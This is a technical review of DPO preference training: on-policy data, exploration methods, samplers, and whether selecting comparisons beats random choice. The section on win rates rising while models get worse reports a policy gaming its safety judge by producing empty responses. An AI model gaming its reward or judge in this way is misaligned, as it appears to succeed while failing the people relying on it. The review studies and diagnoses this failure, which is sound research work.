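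Pan and colleagues count a response as on-policy if the current policy or a recent version of it wrote the response. Generating and labelling new responses throughout training is expensive, so they describe a compromise in which developers generate one large batch before training starts or resumes and mix it with older data. *OffSeeker* (2026) relies on such a batch to train research agents, which are language models that search for information over many steps. A fine-tuned model attempts each task several times, and the researchers pair each of its two best attempts with each of its two worst. Removing ties left about 21,000 comparisons for DPO. The researchers chose this method to avoid the cost of running the agent during reinforcement learning.

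Early studies mostly favoured on-policy data. In 2024, for instance, Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for why online methods outperformed offline ones and concluded that on-policy generation was indispensable. Later results are more mixed. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) describes training three models for two rounds with every combination of on-policy and off-policy responses. Llama 3 did better with on-policy responses in both rounds, Phi-2 did better with off-policy responses in both, and Zephyr did better with off-policy responses in the first round and on-policy responses in the second.

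The proposed explanation is that a model must acquire the preferred behaviour before it can refine it, and that off-policy data work better for the first stage and on-policy data for the second. This is plausible, since a policy that never writes a good answer can't supply one for comparison. But the researchers inferred each model's stage partly from these results, so the three models illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

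### A labeller for every training step

Fully on-policy training needs a labeller who is always available, and a language model can do this job. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, a method that Guo and colleagues introduced that year. At each training step, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, another language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that comparison. The loss can come from DPO or a similar method.

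A language model used as the labeller could also give each response a score. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, argue that asking only for a preference discards information. They report that a model's scores agreed with human judgements more than its preferences did, and that training on the scores worked better than online AI feedback. *JudgmentBench* found the reverse for lawyers, so the usual argument for collecting comparisons may not carry over from people to models.

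### What the data cover

In Xu and colleagues' example, which involved a single comparison, a policy gives 90% of its probability to a response nobody has judged. More data may not solve this problem. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that it can remain even when DPO has learned the rewards of the covered responses almost perfectly.

Their proof uses three responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy generates A and B but never C. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the implicit rewards of A and B are both 0.1 too low. Each response then has e^(−1), or 37%, of its proper probability, and the remaining 63% goes to C. The difference between the implicit rewards of A and B is still correct, so the DPO loss on this pair is as low as it can be. Collecting more labels on A and B wouldn't reveal the mistake.

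Song and colleagues describe the gap with the idea of coverage. The reference policy covers another policy π if the ratio

π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

never exceeds some constant C. For DPO, their guarantee requires one constant that works for every possible policy. If the reference policy writes some response once in a million attempts, C has to be at least a million, because one possible policy always writes that response. The bound on DPO's shortfall in reward grows in proportion to C.

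For the older method, the constant has to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. The KL penalty keeps the trained policy within that range if the reward model's scores are bounded, and developers can bound them by clipping. The constant is never larger than DPO's and may be much smaller, but Song and colleagues note that it can still be exponentially large.

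Moving probability to responses outside the data is sometimes correct. In another of their examples, a response's log-probability depends linearly on two features, apart from a constant. The features are (1, 0) for A, (½, ½) for B and (0, 1) for C, and each response starts with a one-third chance. If labellers see only A and B and prefer B, DPO moves the parameters in the direction (−½, ½). A step of (−1, 1) changes the probabilities to 9% for A, 24% for B and 67% for C. A and B have both become less likely, but C is the best response if the true rewards depend linearly on the same features.

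The DPO loss can't distinguish this useful extrapolation from a harmful one. Song and colleagues' partial remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty calculated on new responses from the policy, which need no labels. When they trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, the penalty raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, HyPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

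New responses can therefore be useful even if nobody judges them. But the penalty only keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and labels are still needed to tell whether an unfamiliar response is good.

### When two draws are too alike

The simplest way to get a new comparison is to have the current policy write two responses, but this wastes labels if the policy has become narrow. Suppose it writes response A 97% of the time, B 2% and C 1%, while the reference policy writes them 40%, 30% and 30% of the time. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 pairs.

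| Responses in the pair | Both from the policy | One from the policy, one from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| The same response twice | 941 | 397 |
| A and B | 39 | 299 |
| A and C | 19 | 295 |
| B and C | Fewer than 1 | 9 |

A pair of identical responses gives DPO no training signal. If C is the best response, only about 20 of the 1,000 comparisons from the policy alone can show this. Long responses are rarely identical, but a pair of explanations that make the same argument in slightly different words is nearly as uninformative.

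Drawing one response from the reference policy helps only if the reference policy writes C reasonably often. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved how badly ordinary on-policy collection can do otherwise. In their example there are just two possible responses, and the reference policy almost never writes the better one. With a fixed, positive probability, every policy that online DPO produces stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective for the first

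½ × e^(1/(8β))

rounds, with one comparison in each. That is about 134,000 rounds when β is 0.01 but only six when β is 0.05. The result applies only when β is below about 0.087, so it doesn't cover the common setting of 0.1. A small β allows the best policy to differ greatly from the reference policy, and that is when the data are most likely to miss the best responses.

### Adding optimism to the loss

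Xie and colleagues' method, XPO, changes the loss so that the policy tries responses that the reference policy would seldom write. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes another, ỹ. A labeller compares them, and the next policy minimises

α × (sum of log π(ỹ|x) over all rounds so far) + (sum of the DPO losses so far)

The number α sets the strength of the extra term. The term is added to the DPO loss and training minimises the total, so it lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses. Other responses gain that probability, which makes them more likely to appear in the next round, when a labeller can judge them. The DPO loss then raises their probability further if they are good and lowers it again if they are bad.

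Reinforcement learning researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting on the most favourable view that the data allow. The new term is optimistic because of DPO's reward formula, in which a response's reward equals its implicit reward plus β log Z(x), the highest value that the objective can reach for that prompt. If a response has a true reward of 1 and an implicit reward of 0.8, β log Z(x) is 0.2. If its implicit reward is instead −0.5, β log Z(x) is 1.5, which is possible only if there are much better responses elsewhere. Lowering the implicit reward of familiar responses therefore amounts to assuming that better ones exist.

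XPO has a guaranteed bound on the number of labels it needs. Halving the remaining shortfall in the objective takes about four times as many comparisons. The bound also depends on how well the best fixed distribution of responses would cover all the policies that the model can express. The reference policy doesn't have to provide that coverage. The bound avoids the exponential growth in 1/β that affects online DPO, but it grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so doubling the range from 1 to 2 multiplies the bound by at least 55. Xie and colleagues say that every earlier guarantee of this kind has the same weakness, which comes from the Bradley-Terry model.

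### Three versions of the same idea

Two other groups proposed nearly the same term at about the same time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) introduced SELM in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, and Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024) introduced value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO) in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*.

| Method | Which responses the labeller sees | Whose responses the extra term makes less likely |
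|---|---|---|
| XPO | One from the current policy, one from the reference policy | The reference policy's |
| SELM | One from the latest policy and two from an existing dataset | The latest policy's, from before the new round of training |
| VPO, online version | Two from the current policy | Those of any fixed distribution that the developer chooses |

SELM keeps the best and worst of its three responses for DPO, then uses the newly trained policy as the reference policy for the next round.

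VPO gives the extra term a plus sign when new labels are available, which makes it optimistic, as in XPO, and a minus sign when the dataset is fixed. With the minus sign, the term raises the probability of responses selected by the developer. This pessimistic approach suits a fixed dataset because nobody will check whether unfamiliar responses are any good. If the developer selects the dataset's preferred responses, the term resembles an existing remedy for DPO's tendency to make them less likely.

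Mei and colleagues proved that VPO's average shortfall shrinks as labels accumulate if rewards are linear in known features. However, their bound contains the factor e^(C/β), where C limits the size of the reward function's parameters. If C is 1 and β is 0.01, this factor exceeds 10^40. XPO's guarantee is much stronger when β is small.

Tests on language models show modest gains. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, after three rounds of training. Automated preference models supplied the labels.

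| Method | Starting model | DPO in rounds | With optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| SELM | Zephyr 7B | 22.2 | 24.3 |
| SELM | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 33.2 | 34.7 |

Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by three or four points between training runs with different random seeds, which is more than any of these gains. Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over three runs, but their DPO model based on Llama 3 had reached 33.9% after the second round, so SELM's lead over the best DPO model was less than a point. The gains all go in the same direction, so a small benefit is likely, but they are much smaller than the exponential advantage in the theory.

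Exploration may also reduce reward at first. In a simulation by Mei and colleagues with ten possible responses, VPO with a suitable α lost less reward in the long run than a method without optimism, but slightly more during the first 100 rounds. Each round used five comparisons, so the first 500 labels brought no net benefit. A language model has far more than ten possible responses, and a project that can collect only a few labels might end before exploration brings a net benefit.

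### Can optimism reward odd text?

The extra term only lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy often produces. It doesn't identify promising ones, and most of the possible token strings that the policy rarely produces are nonsense.

Zhang and colleagues argue that SELM avoids favouring unfamiliar responses indiscriminately. They prove that its extra term reduces the probability of responses from a policy that seeks low implicit rewards while staying close to the current policy. But that policy's formula simplifies to the reference policy, so the theorem only restates that the reference policy's responses become less likely, whether they are good or bad. Which responses become more likely instead depends on the DPO loss and on how the network generalises from the labelled comparisons.

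A labeller can correct the policy once it starts to write strange text, but this uses up labels and works only if the labeller recognises the problem. A reward model acting as labeller is least reliable on text unlike its training data. A small α limits the risk. Zhang and colleagues found that a very small α made SELM behave much like ordinary DPO, while a large one made it too optimistic to work well. XPO showed no sign of damage on the academic tests. It scored 76.0 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, after three rounds, compared with 73.5 before training and 72.9 for DPO without optimism.

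The guarantees also assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the optimistic term makes the loss non-convex even for simple policies, so training can get stuck at a poor solution. They expect this problem to get worse as β approaches zero, which is where exploration should help most.

### Sampling on both sides of the policy

Another approach keeps the DPO loss but changes how the two responses are sampled. Shi and colleagues (2024), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, studied the sampler's effect on how quickly DPO converges. Their analysis assumes that training can adjust the probability of every response separately, which isn't true of a language model.

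Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, developed a similar sampler for language models. Half the time, the current policy writes both responses as usual. The other half, PILAF draws one response from each of two altered policies:

π⁺ is proportional to π × (π / π_ref)^β

π⁻ is proportional to π × (π_ref / π)^β

π⁺ goes further in the direction that training has already taken, and π⁻ goes part of the way back towards the reference policy. PILAF applies the formulas one token at a time. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and training has raised the first one's probability from 20% to 60%. With β at 0.1, π⁺ gives that token a 64% chance and π⁻ gives it 56%. This small difference can add up over a long response.

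These formulas are used because fitting the labels isn't quite the same as improving the policy. The average push from a comparison is q − p, the gap between the true and predicted chances that labellers prefer the first response. If the true reward difference is 1 and the policy's margin is −1, that gap is 0.46. If the true difference is 5 and the margin is 3, the gap is 0.04, although the policy's error in reward is 2 in both cases. Ordinary sampling therefore gives too little weight to errors on pairs with large margins.

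PILAF's exact version compensates by drawing such pairs more often. For a given prompt, the ratio of pairs with a margin of 3 to ties is about 5.5 times what two ordinary draws would give. Feng and colleagues proved that this aligns a DPO step with the direction that improves the true objective, apart from a second-order error. The practical version omits some normalising constants that are hard to compute, so the proof applies to it only approximately.

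PILAF was tested with Llama 3.1 8B on helpful and harmless dialogue. One test used a large batch of labels collected for a second round of training, and the other used new labels collected at every step. Higher rewards are better, so a less negative number is an improvement.

| How the responses were drawn | Reward, second round | KL, second round | Reward, labels at every step | KL, labels at every step |
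|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| Highest and lowest implicit reward out of eight | −10.13 | 32.4 | −5.54 | 12.4 |
| One from the policy, one from the reference policy, with XPO's loss | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

PILAF achieved the highest reward in both tests and the highest score on the full objective, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward. In the second-round test, it matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training, and therefore fewer labels. Generating a pair with PILAF takes about 1.5 times as much computation as two ordinary draws, but far less than generating eight responses.

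XPO's approach earned the lowest reward in both tests. Researchers proposing a competing method ran these tests, and they set β to 0.1, where the theory gives less reason to expect exploration to help. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that optimism reliably improves on ordinary on-policy sampling. PILAF's advantage also needs checking, because the same reward model labelled the comparisons and scored the final policies.

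PILAF can't help in the first round, because the policy and the reference policy are still identical, which makes both altered policies the same as the original. If the starting policy produces too narrow a range of responses, developers need another source of variety, such as responses from other models.

### Waiting for people

Any method that compares new responses throughout training needs labels quickly, which is easy with a model but hard with people. Suppose a team trains for 1,000 steps with 64 new comparisons in each. At the lawyers' median of 1.92 minutes per comparison, labelling would take people more than 2,000 hours, and the processors would be idle after every step until the last label arrived.

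Collecting labels in a few large rounds avoids most of the waiting. But the policy changes during each round, so the later steps train it on responses it no longer typically writes.

Developers can also use experts to improve an automated judge instead of having them assess every response. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tests this without DPO, on the task of writing plans for alignment research experiments. Claude Haiku 4.5 is both the policy and the automated judge, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stands in for a human expert who gives written feedback. The researchers also train directly on the expert's scores, but only to show the best possible performance, because they consider this impractical for language models. A team using this approach with DPO could label new responses throughout training, but it would again depend on a separate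 model to judge text that no expert has seen.

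## Does selecting comparisons beat drawing them at random?

Drawing comparisons at random takes almost no effort, so a selection rule is only worth using if it gives better results. Most researchers who propose a rule for DPO report that it does. In 2026, a team that was not proposing a rule tested one of these rules on newer models and found little or no benefit.

### A test on newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares random choice with a two-stage rule from Muldrew and colleagues, which keeps the prompts on which the policy has the highest entropy, then picks the pairs of responses with the largest margins. The researchers used Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 7B as policies, after fine-tuning each one on preferred responses.

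They then ran DPO online for 625 steps. The current policy generated several responses to each prompt, one of the two methods picked pairs of these responses, a judge labelled the pairs, and DPO updated the policy's LoRA weights. The prompts came from UltraFeedback and from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, which has separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and weak reward model, to three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. They also included Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model, and Beaver, which scores safety. In each setting, the same judge labelled the comparisons and determined the win rate against the starting model.

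The researchers tested 27 combinations of task, policy and judge. The average win rate was higher with selection in 10 of them and with random choice in the other 17. Random choice did better every time a GPT-5 model was the judge, as the win rates below show (in percent, averaged over three seeds).

| Task | Policy | Judge | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-5 mini | 85.5 | 78.5 |
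| Harmlessness | Qwen3 1.7B | GPT-5 mini | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness | Gemma 2B | GPT-5 mini | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 nano | 53.4 | 49.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 mini | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 | 49.0 |

In the last three rows, the policies trained on selected comparisons were about as good as the starting model, which would score 50% against itself. In the harmlessness rows, selection raised accuracy on seven standard benchmarks of general ability by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points more than random choice did.

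Selection also took about 20.2 times as long as random choice. One cycle of generating responses, choosing pairs and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds with selection and 8.95 seconds with random choice. Some of the extra time came from estimating entropy, a step Muldrew and colleagues had recommended leaving out.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They don't know whether the result would hold for models ten times as large. They also compared the methods only at the end of training, so their results wouldn't show any advantage that selection had after the first few hundred labels but later lost.

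### Runs that collapsed

Selection looked much better than random choice in one group of results. When Gemma 2B trained on the harmlessness prompts with Beaver as judge, average benchmark accuracy fell by 9.55 points under random choice (standard deviation 15.90) and rose by 0.06 points under selection (standard deviation 0.36).

With three seeds, a mean of −9.55 and a standard deviation of 15.90 would result if one run lost about 28 points and the other two hardly changed. Selection's apparent advantage may therefore be due to a single bad run. If every run had a one-in-three chance of collapsing regardless of how the comparisons were chosen, there would be a 30% chance that none of the three runs with selection collapsed.

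Similar collapses occurred elsewhere. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 settings under random choice and in three under selection. Two of those three also had drops that large under random choice. In the third, Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback with DeBERTa as judge, accuracy fell by 9.42 points under selection and rose by 1.11 under random choice.

According to the abstract, selection doesn't prevent collapse or reduce variance significantly better than random choice. Later, the researchers suggest it may reduce variance in fragile settings. Both statements can be true, because collapses were less common under selection, but there were too few to rule out luck. The researchers also say the benefit shrinks with stronger models, but their results support this less well. On harmlessness with DeBERTa, for example, Llama 3.2 3B lost 11.54 points under random choice and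 0.88 under selection, a gap as large as Gemma's.

None of the large collapses happened with a GPT-5 judge, so a team worried about them would probably do better to replace a weak judge than to add a selection rule.

### How a win rate can rise while the model gets worse

A policy can win more often by learning what the judge rewards, even if its responses become useless. Oh and colleagues followed 16 responses from Gemma 2B as it trained with Beaver:

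| Training step | Average length (characters) | Empty responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 | 50% |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 | Not reported |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 | Not reported |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 | Not reported |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 | Over 70% |

Beaver scores safety, and many harmlessness prompts invite a harmful answer. An empty response is safe, so it can beat a real attempt by the starting model. If the judge slightly favours the shorter of two responses, DPO makes short responses more likely, the next pairs are shorter still, and this can continue until the responses are empty. The win rate records only which response the judge preferred, so it doesn't show that responses are getting shorter.

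Training with DeBERTa as the judge produced a different failure. When asked what naphthalene does, Llama 3.2 3B generated a statement that an election hadn't been rigged. Policies trained with this judge often had win rates above 90% but lost more than ten points of benchmark accuracy.

Benchmarks can expose such failures, but the ones used here are multiple-choice tests, which only check which listed answer the model assigns the highest probability. A policy that had learned only to stop immediately might still do well on them, because it never has to write anything. Tracking response length and the share of empty responses takes almost no effort and would have revealed Gemma's problem within 200 steps. Reading a few dozen responses would make the DeBERTa failure obvious.

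A second judge that supplied none of the labels is another useful check, because the policy wasn't trained on its preferences. It should differ in kind from the first, since two reward models trained on similar data may reward the same mistakes. Researchers should also report every seed separately, because none of the individual runs scored close to the average of −9.55.

### The studies side by side

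The table compares this study with four others that tested selection for DPO against random choice.

| Study | Policies | Labeller | Evaluator | Seeds | Random baseline | Selection compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-2 and Pythia, 0.8B | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 9 | Pairs from the policy | Win rate 1 to 6 points higher |
| Mehta and colleagues | GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Few | Random prompts and responses | Usually better, but noisy |
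| Lin and colleagues | 2B to 7B | Reward model | Same reward model | Not given in the main text | Pairs from the policy | Generally higher rewards |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Language model | Four benchmarks | Differences under 0.008 treated as noise | Two answers from a pool of 30 models | DRTS 0.081 higher, InfoMax 0.030 lower |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | 1.7B to 7B | Reward models and GPT-5 | Same judge | 3 | Pairs from the policy | Win rate higher in 10 settings, lower in 17 |

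The researchers in the first four studies tested rules they had proposed, so they had a reason to tune their own rule more carefully than the alternatives, though this doesn't make their results wrong.

Muldrew and colleagues' method did worse than random choice in Lin and colleagues' tests on Llama-2, which gives the negative result some independent support. Two other studies are more favourable to using the policy's margins. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) used them to choose which pairs to label over several rounds of training, and report results at least as good as random choice. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) reports gains from selecting comparisons within existing preference datasets, but those comparisons already had labels, so the gains don't show that a team could have bought fewer labels.

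### Why the results differ

With GPT-5 judges, random choice beat selection by 3 to 19 points, so it clearly mattered which comparisons the policy trained on. Oh and colleagues think that almost any comparison will do, because modern models already know most of what they need and training mainly adjusts their style, but in that case the two methods should have tied. Their view does have some support, since the early gains from selection came from very small, old models, and Lin and colleagues say that selection methods differ less on larger ones.

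Selection can also help capable models. Melikidze and colleagues got large gains with an 8B model by looking for pairs with a gap in quality. In *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models*, Kessler, Xia and colleagues (2025) found that selection also helped in supervised fine-tuning. They trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and logic problems that a larger model wrote, each based on an existing example. When they chose those examples at random, they needed 33% to 100% more training data to match the best selection method.

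The most reliable rule in those experiments, and one of the simplest, was to choose the examples where the small model was least certain of its answer. Having a large model score the examples cost far more and worked no better. The experiments used supervised learning on problems with correct answers, so they don't establish what happens with DPO. They do suggest that selection can still help modern models.

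Oh and colleagues' second explanation is that the current policy generated every response, so even a random pair was relevant to what the policy needed to learn. Nobody has tested this by changing the pool of responses and keeping everything else the same. The pool in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments was much more varied, with answers from 30 models, and selection helped most there. Variety probably helps a good selection rule because the rule can pair a strong answer with a weak one, and large gaps in quality may be rare when one policy generates both responses.

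Muldrew and colleagues found a benefit when they used the same judge for labelling and evaluation, but Oh and colleagues did the same and found none, so a shared judge can't by itself explain the disagreement. It can still exaggerate a benefit if a selection rule helps the policy learn the judge's quirks sooner. DRTS did better than random choice even on the three of Melikidze and colleagues' benchmarks that don't use a language model as judge, so separate evaluation doesn't always remove the benefit.

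Small numbers of seeds explain part of it. With three seeds per method and a typical standard deviation of 3 points, two average win rates have to differ by about 7 points for the difference to be significant in a standard t-test. Most of the gains Muldrew and colleagues measured would have been too small to detect. Their largest gain, however, had small standard errors and is very unlikely to be luck. In the GPT-5 results, selection did worse than random drawing every time, so more seeds would probably not reveal a benefit.

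The labelling budget may matter more. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768 labels, by which point their largest-margin rule had lost most of its early lead on film reviews. Oh and colleagues drew on 10,000 examples for each task. For ordinary supervised training on summaries, *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026) similarly found that selection helped most with budgets of about 150 examples, and that random choice caught up with or overtook it in several tests as the budget grew. The researchers attribute this to larger random samples being more likely to represent the whole collection of documents.

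A larger budget can explain why selection loses its lead over random drawing, but not why it falls behind. The most likely cause of that is the selection rule itself. As Lin and colleagues suggested, the comparisons with large margins may come to be mostly ones the policy already gets right, and labels on those change the policy little. That would explain why the Qwen2.5 policies performed about the same as their starting model after training on selected comparisons. Nobody reported how far those policies had moved from the reference policy, though that would have been a simple check.

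The evidence against selection is therefore strongest for rules that select comparisons with high entropy, large margins or uncertain verdicts, and much weaker for rules that select comparisons with a gap in quality, which Oh and colleagues didn't test.

### Verdicts from people

None of the five studies in the table asked people to judge the new responses. Muldrew and colleagues considered this impractical because they had to repeat the experiment for different tasks, selection rules and seeds. The comparisons are selected separately for each run, so the runs can share few labels. Their film-review experiment alone used four selection methods, nine seeds and up to 768 labels per run, for a total of up to about 27,600 labels. At $1.30 each, the lower of Banerjee and colleagues' estimates for human labels, these would cost about $36,000, excluding the cost of evaluating the results.

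Models are also more consistent than people. Before choosing GPT-4 as their labeller, Muldrew and colleagues asked it to judge 50 comparisons twice, and it gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time. GPT-3.5 did so only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another less often than GPT-4 agreed with itself. The two measures aren't quite the same, but the difference suggests that human labels are noisier than simulated ones. If selection methods differ less on noisy data, as Lin and colleagues expect, experiments with model labellers may overstate the benefit of selection with people.

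The closest evidence with human labels comes from text classification. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), researchers trained models to detect hate speech on TikTok, using labels from people and from language models. None of their four selection rules reliably beat random choice with either kind of label. The entropy-based rule scored highest in 11 of 12 comparisons, but its lead was small.

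Switching from human labellers to a language model made more difference than selecting which examples to label. Three of the four classifiers reached their best results with 25,000 labels from a language model, at about a tenth of the cost of the full set of human labels. Selecting examples made human labelling cheaper, but it still cost more than having a language model label everything. Classifying posts is simpler than comparing two long responses, so the saving may not carry over to preference data.

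### When the labels saved pay for the computing

Selection saves money when

labels saved × price per label > added computing cost

The timings in *Random Is Hard to Beat* allow a rough estimate of computing costs. If each cycle collects 64 labels (the training batch size) and renting the H200 used for the timings costs $3 an hour, computing for 10,000 labels costs about $1 with random choice and $24 with selection. Selection takes 20 times as long but adds only about $22.

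The table compares a language model that labels at one cent per comparison (the lower of Banerjee and colleagues' estimates) with a lawyer who labels at $4 (the lower of the two figures from *JudgmentBench*). The last row assumes a policy that needs 20 times as much processor time.

| | Language model, $0.01 per label | Lawyer, $4 per label |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 10,000 random labels | $100 | $40,000 |
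| Added computing for 10,000 selected labels | $22 | $22 |
| Labels that selection must save to break even | About 1,800 | 6 |
| The same, with a much larger policy | About 7,800 | About 110 |

With the language model, selection is worth its $22 only if it reaches the same quality with at least 18% fewer labels, because the same money would buy about 2,200 more random labels. With a much larger policy, selection would have to save more than three quarters of the labels, and labelling everything would be simpler.

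When lawyers label the comparisons, the extra computing costs so little relative to the labels that saving 6 labels in 10,000 would cover it. This weighs against Oh and colleagues' argument that the extra time makes even small gains hard to justify. The same reasoning applies to medical assistance, which Zhao and Jun give as another case where each label may need expert knowledge.

When labels are expensive, the danger is choosing a selection rule that does worse than random. If selection needed 10% more labels to reach the same quality, the lawyers' bill would rise by $4,000. The extra cost could be larger, because in the GPT-5 results the policies trained on selected comparisons did worse than those trained on random ones with the same number of labels.

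A selection rule that works could save far more. Melikidze and colleagues got better results from 5,000 to 10,000 selected comparisons than from 60,000 random ones. At $4 per label, needing 50,000 fewer labels would save $200,000. Their method needs 30 responses to each prompt, or 300,000 responses for 10,000 comparisons. Assuming 500 tokens per response and a price of $1 per million tokens, generating them would cost $150. However, a language model labelled their data, so the saving with lawyers is hypothetical.

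A team could test this itself by training one policy on random comparisons and another on selected ones, then asking its experts to judge both against a fixed opponent. But reliably distinguishing a win rate of 56% from one of 60% takes about 2,400 verdicts on each policy. At $4 each, the verdicts would cost about $19,000, nearly half the cost of the 10,000 labels, and would cover only one training run per method. Most projects that rely on expert labels will therefore have to choose a rule based on other people's experiments, in which a model did the labelling.
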